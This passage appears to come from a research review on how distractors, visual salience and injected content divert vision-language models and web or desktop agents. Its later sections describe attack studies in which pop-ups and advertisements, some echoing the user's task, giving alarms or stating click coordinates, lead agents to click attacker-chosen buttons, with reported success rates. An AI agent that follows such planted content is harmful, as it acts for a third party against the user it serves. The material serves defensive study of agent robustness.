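Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a distractor another way to affect the result. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* tested four reasoning models on 4,050 pictures of animals, vehicles and instruments, with up to four objects added to each. Some added objects suggested a wrong answer, such as a birdcage next to a vehicle. Others fitted the right answer or were unrelated to any of the options.

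Accuracy fell further as the number of distractors grew. Objects that suggested a wrong answer did the most harm, while those that fitted the right answer did little or none. In the study's geometry problems, unrelated tables did more harm than additional shapes or anything else added, so closeness in meaning does not always make a distractor worse. Irrelevant sentences in the written question also lowered accuracy and, unlike objects in the picture, made the reasoning longer.

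With objects in the picture as distractors, the reasoning stayed about the same length because descriptions of the distractors replaced descriptions of the target. In one model, accuracy was above 97% when less than a fifth of the visual details in the reasoning belonged to distractors and close to zero when more than half did. The written details influenced the answer, since accuracy improved when the researchers stopped the final answer from drawing on the words about distractors and fell when they blocked the words about the target. The correlation alone would not have shown this, because the model could have already reached a wrong answer and then produced details to support it.

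Here too, visual information does harm through text, although in this case the model writes the text itself. A model that describes the birdcage may have mistaken it for the object it should classify, so this is not clearly post-selection interference. Larger distractors also took up more of the reasoning and lowered accuracy more, which is compatible with a role for salience, but a larger object also gives the model more to describe.

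### Weak answers are easier to overturn

A distractor's effect also depends on how strongly the model initially favoured the right answer. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected questions that models could answer from a picture but not from its caption. One is about the colour of a flag on a ship in a painting, and the caption describes scenes from Greek mythology without mentioning the flag. Zhou and colleagues counted a model as distracted if it answered correctly from the picture alone but wrongly once they added the caption.

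This happened on 3.4% to 13.6% of the questions that each of seven small open models had answered correctly. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the caption with other text of the same length, the rate always fell, so the extra length was not the whole cause. They also measured the answer margin before adding the caption. The margin is the score of the right option minus the score of the best wrong one:

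$$M=z_{\text{right}}-\max_{k\ne\text{right}}z_k$$

The caption changed the answers to some questions but not others. In a random pair with one question of each kind, the question whose answer changed had the smaller margin about 87% of the time, or 92% on a harder set of questions. The same principle applies in the priority calculation, where noise is more likely to reverse a small gap than a large one. But here the gap is between possible answers, not regions of an image, and it does not measure how conspicuous the distractor is.

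Zhou and colleagues also reduced the resolution of the pictures, and the same models became easier to distract. On a screen, small text or a tiny close button might weaken the right answer in the same way and make the agent easier to divert. That would be a reason to make targets clearer as well as distractors less prominent, but the study did not test this on agents.

Stronger models are less affected but not immune. With human-written captions meant to steer them towards a wrong option, the open models changed 27.4% of their correct answers on average, compared with 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Telling the open models that the caption might be irrelevant did not reduce distraction, and asking them to reason step by step increased it.

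In the open models, the wrong answer usually took over abruptly in the middle or late layers. Until then, the four options had roughly equal support, so it is doubtful that the caption overturned an answer the model had already reached. The model could answer correctly from the picture alone, but with the caption present it may never have reached the correct answer.

### Are flanker and Stroop interference better parallels?

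Distractors also slow people down and cause mistakes when people know exactly where the target is and don't have to search for it. In the flanker task that Barbara and Charles Eriksen published in 1974, people respond only to the middle letter in a row, and might press one key for X or C and another for B or V. XXCXX is easy because both letters require the same key. XXBXX is harder because X and B require different keys.

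In the Stroop task, the target and distractor are in the same place. People have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that people in the original experiment took 110.3 seconds to name 100 ink colours when the words conflicted with them, compared with 63.3 seconds for plain coloured squares. Conflicting ink colours did not slow people down when they only had to read the words.

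In the Stroop task, the word and its ink colour are in the same place, so the interference can't come from attending to the wrong location. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) notes that it can arise at several points, from the start of the task to the production of the answer. Interference in the flanker task may also arise before the final response, because some attention may spill over to the neighbouring letters.

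Models show similar effects. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave text-only models a version of the Eriksens' task. They were nearly always correct when the outer letters agreed with the middle one, but only about 40% to 60% of the time when the letters conflicted. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* tested VLMs and found some of the largest effects in flanker-style tasks, where conflict lowered accuracy by more than 40 points on average.

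Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave models the Stroop task. When a colour word was printed in ink of a different colour, CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, identified the word in 97.8% of images but the ink colour in only about 20%. When the researchers scrambled the letters so they no longer spelled a colour, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink. The text's size, position and colour stayed the same, so the interference came mainly from the word's meaning rather than from how conspicuous it was.

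Results varied more for models that write their answers. When the word and ink colour conflicted, Qwen2-VL-7B named the right colour in 60% of images when asked a short question, but in only 31% when the prompt told it to ignore the word. Across other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Not all models favour words over colours as people do. In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, 37 of 43 models read the word and named the colour about equally well.

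Flanker and Stroop tasks are a better human parallel than capture for the errors that remain after Qwen2.5-VL finds the right image. In both cases, irrelevant material affects the response even though the person or model has identified what matters. The match is imperfect because flankers and Stroop words suggest a specific wrong response, while Huynh and colleagues tried to exclude images that could support any answer. The conflict also mostly slows people down, whereas a model that answers in a single pass cannot slow down and can only make more mistakes.

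The parallel is less certain for computer-use agents, because clicking is itself a form of selection. Once an agent has identified the right button, it only has to write the coordinates, whereas a model that has found the right image still has to answer a question about it. A distractor may therefore have less opportunity to interfere after selection. If it does interfere at that stage, the agent could click somewhere that is neither the target nor the distractor, which capture does not predict.

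An experimenter could test this by telling an agent which button is correct and leaving the distractor on the screen. If the agent still made more wrong clicks with the distractor than without it, failure to find the button could not explain the difference. But the agent might be obeying the distractor's text, so the test would also need a version whose distractor contains no instruction.

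## Conspicuous appearance when the meaning stays the same

Two research groups have tested agents by changing how an element looks while keeping its words, its function and the user's request the same, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) reports that background colour and size strongly influence what agents click. *EVA* (Lu, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that the look of a pop-up hardly matters and that whether an agent clicks depends on the pop-up's message.

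Changing an element's style can affect its visibility as well as its salience. An element is visible if the agent can make it out, so it must be on the screen, uncovered and legible. It is salient if it differs strongly from its surroundings. Plain black text on a white page is visible without being salient. An orange box can be salient even when it is too blurred to read. Only an effect of salience supports the second premise of the capture explanation.

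### Restyling one item on a page

Yu and colleagues saved pages listing laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news on NPR. They made 48 versions of the first item on each page, all with the same text and function. Some versions changed the background colour, text colour, font, text size or sharpness, or the size of the card that holds the item's picture and text. Others moved the item elsewhere on the page.

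They tested OpenAI's computer-use agent and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (UI-TARS, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V). Each agent had 50 trials per version. The agent saw one screenful at a time, could scroll up and down, and ended the trial by clicking an item. The click rate is the share of trials in which it clicked the restyled item.

Strong background colours raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. The table shows each agent's click rates, averaged over the websites. The background column gives the colour that worked best on that agent, so it overstates the effect of a typical colour.

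| Agent | Original | Best background | Moved to sidebar | Moved to end of list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's agent | 36.4% | 49.6% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| UI-TARS | 25.6% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32.0% | 61.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| GLM-4.1V | 28.0% | 77.0% | 13.0% | 3.0% |

The effect of colour is probably real, since six of the seven main background colours produced click rates that differed from the original's at the 5% significance level. But it can't depend on contrast alone. One purple background raised the click rate of OpenAI's agent to 44.5% and cut GLM-4.1V's to 6%, although the card stood out equally from its neighbours for both. The purple may have made the text harder for one model to read, or the models may have learned different associations with coloured boxes.

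The evidence on size is weaker. Cards enlarged to 1.2 and 1.5 times their normal size got 12 and 20 points more clicks than a card shrunk to 0.8 times that size. But neither enlargement made a statistically significant difference compared with the original card. Qwen3-VL clicked the largest card 68% of the time and the smallest 10%, but UI-TARS clicked the smallest card more often than the original.

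Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect across agents, although larger text raised the click rate of UI-TARS from 25.6% to 40.9%. Three of the five text colours passed the significance test, including a near-black that hardly differs from the original text on most sites. With about 50 tests, chance would produce two or three such results, so a single significant result is weak evidence of an effect.

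Yu and colleagues also had another model check whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned the restyled item, and they treat a mention as a sign that the agent noticed it. With the background colour that was most effective on GLM-4.1V, clicks rose from 28% to 77% while mentions fell from 41% to 40%. The colour seems to have changed which item the model preferred, not whether it noticed the item. But mentions are an imperfect measure, because the agents had instructions to describe every visible item before acting.

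### A choice with no wrong answer

The agents in this experiment were told to use their own judgement to find "the BEST" laptop, hotel or other item on the page, but not what made one item better than another. Any item was therefore an acceptable answer, so an agent that picked the laptop with the orange background was still doing what the user wanted and had not been diverted. The experiment supports the claim that salience can raise an item's rank, but it did not test whether this happens when choosing the item would conflict with the goal.

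Salience should matter most when the goal leaves several options nearly equal, because a small advantage can then decide between them. A standard model of choice shows how large this effect is by using softmax to turn the items' scores into probabilities, just as an attention head uses it to turn scores into weights.

If $p$ is the probability of choosing an item, adding $s$ to its score multiplies its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^s$. The four agents clicked the original item 30.5% of the time on average. The colour raised that by 11.7 points to 42.2%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.66. The same factor would raise a 50% chance to 62%, but a 1% chance to only 1.7%. A colour with a large effect on a free choice could therefore have almost no effect on an item the agent has good reason to reject.

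This calculation assumes that the factor stays the same when the agent has a precise target. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with an exact request, such as one for a named laptop, and putting the strong colour on a different laptop.

The closest test varied position and labels instead of colour. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) showed models pictures of shelves holding 12 products, each labelled with a letter from A to L, and rotated the products through every position. When given only a product category, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash favoured the top shelf and the letter A. A product's odds of being chosen were 1.9 to 3.3 times as high on the top shelf as on the bottom one, and 2.3 to 8.8 times as high with the letter A as with an average letter.

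When the instruction described a need that only one product met, the same models chose that product on 90% to 96% of the shelves. The clear goal almost cancelled the effects of position and letter, which had been strong when the models chose freely. But a clear goal helps only if the model can identify the right product. Two much smaller models chose correctly on 22% and 23% of the shelves, and they also often failed to find a product by name.

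The results for price were similar. The three larger models could read nearly every price tag, but price hardly affected their choices until the instructions described a shopper on a budget. In Guided Search terms, the goal changed how much weight the models gave to a visible property.

In people, salience also has a small effect on free choices. *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* reports an experiment in which people chose the healthier of two foods 53% of the time when it was more salient, 50% when neither stood out and 47% when the other food did. Taste mattered much more. People chose the healthier food 71% of the time when they had rated it tastier and 29% when they had rated it less tasty.

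Salience had about the same effect in both taste conditions. The choice model predicts this, because 71% and 29% are equally far from an even choice, so the result doesn't test whether salience only breaks ties. Testing that would require comparing a weak preference with a much stronger one. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review, cites experiments in which salience led people to choose against their initial preferences, and the effect can be stronger under time pressure or mental load. So salience can do more than break ties in people, at least when they have little capacity to think about the choice.

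### Edited photographs

Editing the pictures that models choose between has much larger effects. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) gave nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of pictures of products, houses, hotels or job candidates. An image-editing model, instructed to keep the main object the same, had made some of the pictures more appealing. One round of editing raised a picture's chance of selection by roughly 20 to 40 points. Further rounds, guided by a judge model's feedback, often added another 10 to 30.

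Cherep and colleagues attribute these effects to visual presentation, but many of the edits also changed what the pictures showed. Houses gained pools and lost power lines, hotels gained velvet armchairs, and job candidates' casual clothes became business suits. A house with a pool is a more attractive purchase, so an agent may choose it for the pool rather than because the picture is more salient. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some changes may have added real value. Other edits, such as warmer light, changed only the appearance, but the experiments do not separate the effect of light from the effect of the added objects.

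In an online study, 154 participants also chose the edited versions more often than the originals, about 56% to 68% of the time compared with about 30%. The models' preferences may partly reflect what people find attractive in pictures.

Park and Kim (2025) found in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* that vivid colour did not make images seem more persuasive. They asked four VLMs whether the image supported the message persuasively in each of 562 image-message pairs on which human raters had agreed. The images that people judged persuasive were slightly less colourful than the others, and the models' judgements showed the same tendency, though the differences were mostly not significant. When an image contained an object central to the message, the odds of a "persuasive" verdict were 2.0 to 2.9 times as high for the models and 3.4 times as high for people.

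Both people and models also judged an image persuasive somewhat more often if its conspicuous parts lay near the centre or near the points where photographers conventionally place their subjects. These are correlations in judgements about images, so they do not show what would make an agent click. They do suggest that a model's response to colour depends on whether the colour suits the content, as green might suit a message about the environment.

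### One pop-up message in eighteen styles

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Lu and colleagues gave agents definite tasks, such as finding who sent the oldest unread email in a search. The agents worked on saved copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube while a pop-up covered part of the page. The attack success rate was the share of trials in which the agent clicked the button the pop-up was meant to make it click.

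In a pilot with 100 tasks, Lu and colleagues tested 18 versions of a pop-up with the same message, combining three sizes, three horizontal positions and two text colours. The largest pop-up had almost five times the area of the smallest. Success rates ranged from 13.3% to 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.3% to 40.0% for GPT-4V. Red text did not reliably attract more clicks than black. In one comparison, changing the text from black to red reduced the success rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 19.4% to 14.4%.

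Lu and colleagues then kept the appearance fixed and rewrote the message. Average success rose from 16.2% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 23.6% to 61.4% for GPT-4V. They conclude that meaning, not appearance, is the main cause of success.

The conflict with Yu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. One group calls an average gain of 11.7 points a strong influence, while the other calls a spread of 11.7 points stable because it compares that spread with the much larger effect of rewriting. The spread also overstates the effect of appearance, because it is the gap between the best and worst of 18 results, and chance tends to widen that gap. A success rate of 35% measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so chance could account for much of the variation.

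The pilot tested only a narrow range of appearances. Every version was an opaque white box on top of the page, with black or red text. None had the strong background colours that worked best in the other experiment, and none moved or flashed. Lu and colleagues can therefore conclude that these differences in size, position and text colour mattered little, but they can't extend that conclusion to appearance in general.

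The pilot also does not establish whether the box itself captures the agent. All 18 versions covered part of the page, so even the least conspicuous was quite salient. If any large box on top of a page captures an agent on some fraction of trials, changing its size would make little difference, and capture could still explain some of the clicks. An experimenter would have to test this by putting the same message and button into the page's ordinary layout, where they would be just as legible but much less conspicuous.

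The comparison is also unfair because Lu and colleagues optimised the wording but not the look. They revised the messages using feedback on how agents had responded, whereas the 18 styles came from a fixed grid. Another of their tests partly answers this objection. When a language model wrote the messages without any rules learned from earlier attempts, success still reached 38.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 44.4% for GPT-4V. Those gains of more than 20 points exceed the spread between styles, although the messages were still meant to be effective.

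Rewriting the messages lowered the success rate for GPT-4V from 26.4% to 18.5% on the email tasks but raised it from 24.3% to 94.7% on the shopping tasks. A message's effect seems to depend on the setting and the model. Rewriting can change both how relevant a pop-up seems and how forceful its instruction to act is, so even a large effect of wording does not show which of these matters.

The pilot tested two old models, GPT-4V from 2023 and Qwen2.5-VL from early 2025. Lu and colleagues also found large gains from rewritten messages on three other models, but did not vary the pop-up's look for them. It is unknown whether current agents are equally insensitive to appearance.

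### Visible enough to act on

Lu and colleagues expected changes in appearance to matter less once a pop-up was visible. This suggests that appearance matters mainly up to the point where the agent can read the message. An agent can't respond to a message it can't read, but making a readable message larger or brighter may have little further effect.

Yu and colleagues tested blurred versions of the items, which show what happens below the threshold. Blurring only an item's picture usually had little effect. When they blurred the whole card, including its text, the rate at which OpenAI's agent clicked the item fell from 36.4% to 6.4% with the mildest blur and to 2.0% with the strongest. The agent mentioned the item in its reasoning in 65% of trials with the original card and in 6% with the strongest blur.

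A single blurred card stands out in one respect, because the cards around it are sharp. If standing out were enough to attract clicks, the card should have regained some of the clicks it lost. The agents apparently needed to read a card before they would choose it.

Pop-ups that are hard to understand may also divert agents less. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested six agents on dark patterns, which are designs that push users towards choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers made eight versions of one subscription pop-up, changing its look, its underlying code or both. Three agents never fell for the original, so their susceptibility could not fall any further. In the other three, none of the three kinds of change raised average susceptibility, and some lowered it.

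One of those agents, DoBrowser, stopped falling for the pop-up entirely after purely visual changes. But it also stopped completing the task, probably because it could no longer work out how to get past the pop-up. The researchers ran each version only three times per agent, so the result is consistent with a visibility threshold but doesn't establish that there is one.

In the same study, an agent called BrowserUse clicked the donation button in a political advertisement when its task was to retrieve a sentence from an article. It was working only from the page's code and text, with no screenshot, so the advertisement's colours and size could not have caused the click. BrowserUse ignored the advertisement when it was the only distraction, and clicked it only when three obstructive pop-ups were also active. This is a single case, but it shows that an agent can be diverted without visual salience.

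### Position and the order of the input

Position had a larger and more consistent effect than style in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. An item moved to the end of the list lost most of its clicks, although it looked the same. Some of that loss may have occurred because agents chose an item before scrolling to the end. The rest could come from agents having learned that web pages usually put the best results first, or from a general preference for whatever comes early in the input.

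Kim and colleagues found evidence that input order affects which shelf a model prefers. When they turned the shelf pictures upside down, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash favoured the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. When the four shelves came as separate images in random order, both models favoured whichever came first. The models could read the bottom shelf about as well as the top one, so the preference arose while they were choosing. People choosing from shelf photographs have a much weaker preference for the top shelf. Being there multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by only about 1.1.

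*When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports a similar effect for separate pictures. A Qwen model chose the first picture 44.8% of the time, against 27.8% for random choice, and the preference remained when arbitrary codes replaced the letters A to D. Not every task produces such a preference. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and language models chose songs from 48 display positions, and position affected most of the models less than it affected the people.

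When Yu and colleagues moved an item to the page header, the click rate fell from 25.6% to 8.0% for UI-TARS, from 36.4% to 19.0% for OpenAI's agent and from 28% to 14% for GLM-4.1V. Moving it to a banner also reduced clicks for the last two agents. Input order cannot explain the header result, since the move put the item nearer the top of the image. A learned expectation about page layout fits better, because headers and banners usually contain menus and promotions, not search results.

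This evidence is weaker than the evidence for an effect of list order. Across agents and websites, the differences for the header, banner and sidebar were not statistically significant, even though clicks in the sidebar fell steeply for all four agents. Some positions were also impossible on some pages, so there were fewer results to compare.

### Banner blindness

People often overlook things that look like advertising, even large and colourful ones, a habit known as banner blindness. *The influence of banner advertisements on attention and memory* credits Benway and Lane with showing that web users tend to avoid looking at banners. In an early eye-tracking study by Drèze and Hussherr, described in *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, people searching websites looked at just under half of the banners, less often than the banners' size and location would predict. Only 46.9% of participants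 remembered seeing any banner.

Drèze and Hussherr concluded that people recognised banners in their peripheral vision and deliberately avoided looking at them. If so, banner blindness is an everyday example of people learning to avoid salient distractors, as they do in laboratory experiments.

The drop in clicks on headers and sidebars looks similar, but agents may reject such items after processing them. When the item was in the header, GLM-4.1V mentioned it in 92% of trials but clicked it in only 14%, so it had clearly processed the item. But when the item was in the sidebar, UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL mentioned it less than half as often as in its original place, which is closer to overlooking it.

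Agents also passed over realistic advertisements in *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025), an experiment on a copy of an Austrian news site. In 120 runs of tasks that could lead to a subscription, three agents built on BrowserUse never clicked the vertical banners at the sides of the page, although those banners also led to the subscription page. They instead used a link in the header or a strip at the bottom labelled "Order Now".

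The banners' appearance probably had little to do with this, because those three agents relied mainly on the page's code. When Nitu and colleagues added a proper button to the banners' code, the agents began to click one of the banners. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (Stöckl and Nitu, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on a hotel-booking site, in which agents neither ignored advertisements nor systematically avoided them, and responded mainly to keywords and to structured facts such as prices.

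OpenAI's Operator is the more relevant case because it worked from pixels. In all 30 runs it clicked the ordinary "Subscribe" link in the header and never a side banner, even though several more colourful banners led to the same place. Automatic capture predicts many clicks on such banners. However, this result comes from a single page, tested in June 2025, where the header offered an easy alternative.

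## Elements that resemble the target or mention the task

If contingent capture applies to agents, a button that resembles the target should divert them more often than an irrelevant banner. This prediction is harder to test on agents than on people in the laboratory, because an element on a screen can match the task in several ways.

Suppose the user wants to check out and the checkout button is grey. Another grey button of the same shape looks like the target. A blue link below the total price looks different but is where the agent may expect the target to be. A box of text about buying the item in the cart mentions the user's goal, even if it doesn't look like a button. Laboratory searches for coloured shapes involve appearance and, to some extent, location, but not text about the searcher's goal.

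Agents confuse similar elements even on screens where researchers have not added any. *GUI-G²* (2025) reports in its failure analysis that a model chose wrongly when several elements shared visual features or a spatial arrangement and the instruction was too vague to tell them apart. Because the analysis starts from the errors, it cannot show that the resemblance caused them. Researchers would have to add similar elements to the screen to test that.

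### Look-alike icons

Yang and colleagues began with 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. Each had an instruction and a known target, which two specialised models had clicked correctly. The researchers then added icons from real interfaces and tested 19 models from eight families, leaving out any screenshot that a model got wrong without the icons. They limited how far an icon could overlap the target, so that a miss would not simply mean that the target was hidden. They also limited how similar an icon could be to the target, so that it was not a copy.

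Yang and colleagues used a search procedure to choose the icons and their positions, with up to 15 attempts per screenshot. For comparison, they added random icons in random places. The table shows how often five of the models missed the target at least once.

| Model | Random icons | Chosen icons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 7.6% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% | 31.7% |
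| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% |

Chosen icons caused more misses than random icons in all five models, and the difference was much larger for clicks on the icons themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked a chosen icon on 15.3% of the screenshots, while clicks on random icons were close to zero for every model. When random icons caused a miss, the model had usually clicked something already on the screen.

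Yang and colleagues also continued the search after a model's first miss. In these further trials, UI-TARS clicked a chosen icon 22.7% of the time and a random one 0.75% of the time. For GUI-Owl-7B, the figures were 16.0% and 0.45%. UI-TARS missed the target in about 58% of the further trials with either kind of icon, probably because those screenshots were hard anyway. Counting only misses would therefore have hidden the effect of the choice of icon on where UI-TARS clicked.

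These results count against automatic capture. The random icons could be up to a fifth of the screen's width or height and had no connection with the page, so many must have been conspicuous, yet the models almost never clicked them. In a pilot with about 20 screenshots and icons unrelated to the target, the click landed within 1% of the screen's diagonal from the target's centre in over 95% of attempts (about 15 pixels on a 1280 by 800 screen).

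The case for contingent capture is weaker because Yang and colleagues did not vary salience separately from resemblance. The chosen icons may also have been larger than the random ones or have contrasted more with the page. An experimenter could separate the two effects by showing the same icon in bright and dull versions, then replacing it with icons in the same place that resemble the target less.

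A second problem is that the search kept any icon that moved the click away from the target. The icons that survived could share resemblance to the target, the most obvious candidate, or any other property that misleads models. The similarity score also mixed appearance with meaning, and some of the strategies for choosing icons did not depend on likeness to the target. The icons did work on more than one model. GUI-Owl-7B missed 51.7% of targets with icons chosen by testing them on UI-TARS, and 51.0% with icons chosen by testing them on GUI-Owl-7B itself. This suggests a shared weakness, but it could come from similar training and have nothing to do with resemblance.

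Larger general-purpose models were harder to mislead. With chosen icons, Qwen3-VL's miss rate fell from 38.5% at 2 billion parameters to 25.5% at 32 billion. But the rate for OpenCUA, a model specialised in operating interfaces, rose from 51.6% at 7 billion parameters to 56.5% at 32 billion. Yang and colleagues suggest that specialised training may teach models to rely on local patterns such as an icon's shape. If so, learning what targets usually look like makes models easier to mislead with look-alikes.

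Training can also reduce the confusion. For *ConClick*, Zhang and colleagues collected 4,292 pairs of a target and a wrong element that a model had clicked instead. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to score the target above the wrong element, using scores derived from its attention weights. The model's accuracy on a test of professional software rose from 54.7% to 66.0%, though some of the gain may come from the ordinary examples that made up the other half of the training data.

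That improvement fits the idea that regions compete for priority, but capture would require the wrong element to get a higher attention score than the target. When Zhang and colleagues examined the untrained model's errors, they found only that its attention scores did not consistently favour the target.

### Elements in the expected place

To measure the effect of location, Yang and colleagues chose icons by the same method but placed them at random. UI-TARS then missed the target on 27.4% of screenshots, compared with 33.0% when the search also chose the locations, and clicked an added icon on 16.3%, compared with 23.7%. The other comparisons gave similar differences, so location contributed to the effect, but most of the effect remained with random placement.

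This experiment tests whether some places are more effective than others, which is not quite the same as whether agents click where they expect the target. The stale clicks in *AndroidReality* are better evidence of expectation because they landed at the target's usual position. Any element in that spot would have received the click, whatever it looked like.

Closeness to the target does not explain most ordinary errors. Zhang and colleagues drew a box around each target, three times the target's width and height. Wrong clicks were denser inside the box, but more of them landed on elements outside it than inside.

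Location can matter for agents that read a page as a list of elements. Nitu and colleagues report that such agents go through the list from top to bottom and stop at the first satisfactory element, so they can select an early element even when a later one is a better match. A related effect occurs in people, who are distracted more by a letter inside the region they are searching than by one outside it. However, the effect in people comes from choosing where to look rather than from accepting the first adequate answer.

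### Pop-ups that mention the user's task

The best-known evidence that mentioning the goal diverts agents comes from a 2024 pop-up study by Zhang and colleagues. They tested five of the best models at the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on easy desktop and web tasks. On average, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps when one was on the screen.

Zhang and colleagues' pop-up had a heading, a request to click and a button label. The standard heading summarised the user's task, which a real attacker would rarely know. They compared it with a heading based on another model's guess at the task and with a general alarm about a threat to the computer. They also tested a pop-up with no text. The two desktop agents below used GPT-4 Turbo, and the web agent used GPT-4o. The agents with marked screenshots also received a text description of the elements.

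| Pop-up | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, marked | Web, marked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summary of the task | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Guess at the task | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
| General alarm | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| No text | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The blank pop-up is a fairly direct test of salience because it was still a box on top of the page, and agents almost never clicked it. A blank box is probably somewhat less conspicuous than one with text, but if capture were automatic, agents would still have clicked it more than a few times. Halving the size of the standard pop-up also made little difference, with rates of 87.4%, 90.1% and 60.0%.

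The guess drew far fewer clicks than the accurate summary in all three settings, as expected if a pop-up works by matching the goal. The agents' written reasoning does not always show this effect. Zhang and colleagues read 50 examples of each desktop agent clicking the pop-up. The marked agent mentioned the heading in 62% of its examples, but the screenshot agent mentioned it in only 2%, even though changing the heading from a summary to a guess cut that agent's clicks by 39 percentage points.

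### Why did an alarm work?

Relevance alone doesn't easily explain the response to the alarm, which has nothing to do with the user's task. A guess should at least sometimes be right, so the alarm should have attracted fewer clicks than the guess, but it attracted far more from both desktop agents. Only the web agent responded more to the guess, and it rarely clicked either.

Salience does not explain the result, because the alarm and the guess differed in wording, not in the design of the box. Salience does not include meaning, though an alarm may stand out to a person because of what it means.

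Zhang and colleagues suggest that the screenshot agent tried to deal with the threat before continuing with the task. For the marked agents, the alarm also appeared in the text description of the screen, and they think safety training on text made those agents more cautious. This could explain why the two desktop agents, which used the same model, had rates of 90.0% and 58.3%. But they did not test this explanation by removing the alarm from the text description. The web agent's 1.1% is harder to interpret because its model and tasks were also different.

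The alarm might also count as relevant in a broader sense, because a threat to the computer could interfere with any task. An agent might therefore treat the click as a necessary first step. A wrong guess about the task could have the opposite effect by suggesting that the pop-up belongs to a different one. On this account, a message diverts an agent by making the click seem useful for the goal, whether or not it mentions the goal.

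A simpler possibility is that the request to click was the main reason the agents were diverted. The request was the same under all three headings, so the alarm may have added nothing. The guess may have made the request less effective by making the pop-up seem out of place. A version with the same request under a neutral heading could have tested this, but the experiment didn't include one.

Later studies suggest that alarms have no reliable effect of their own. In *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o clicked an advertisement with a similar alarm in 20.8% of tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 1.4%. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026), GPT-4o clicked a pop-up about an urgent system update in 62% of runs and one offering a discount in 53%. With 45 tasks, that difference could easily be chance.

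### The same pop-up with a different request

Zhang and colleagues also changed the request while keeping the task summary as the heading. The standard request told the desktop agents exactly where to click. When the screenshot agent had to work out the pop-up's location itself, its click rate fell from 93.3% to 11.3%. The pop-up was still on the screen and mentioned the user's task, so its presence and relevance can't explain the original rate.

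Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent having trouble locating the pop-up. The marked desktop agent, which could select the pop-up by its number, still clicked it 72.8% of the time. If their explanation is right, the pop-up may have attracted the screenshot agent even when the agent failed to click it.

The agent's success at its tasks suggests that, when the request did not give a location, it mostly carried on with its task rather than trying and failing to click the pop-up. It completed 14% of its tasks (7 of 50), close to the 18% (9 of 50) it completed with no pop-up. When the request gave a random location, the agent clicked the pop-up about as rarely (11.8%) but completed only 2% of its tasks (1 of 50), presumably because it kept clicking the location it was given. An agent that kept trying to click the pop-up and missing should have done equally badly, though these counts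 are small.

A location stated on the screen gives the agent coordinates to copy. The screenshot agent's reasoning repeated the location in 88% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues read. In another example, an agent decided to fill in the departure field on an airline's website. Its reasoning did not mention the pop-up, but it clicked the location given in the pop-up's request. This looks like post-selection interference, because the agent had named the right element before it wrote the wrong coordinates, but a single example does not show how common this is.

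### Advertisements fitted to a guessed goal

An advertiser usually does not know what a user has asked an agent to do. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether an advertisement becomes more effective when its text includes likely user goals, which a model guessed from the website's home page. The table shows the share of tasks in which an agent clicked the advertisement.

| Agent | Input | Standard text | Text with guessed goals |
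|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Text only | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | Text and screenshot | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text only | 37.9% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text and screenshot | 66.7% | 77.3% |

The guessed goals increased the click rate in every case, by between 1 and 26 percentage points. When GPT-4o received a screenshot, its click rate was already above 93%, so it could hardly rise. The odds of a click, which are less affected by such ceilings, rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.9. Some of the increase may have come from better writing, since the model also rewrote the advertisement to be persuasive.

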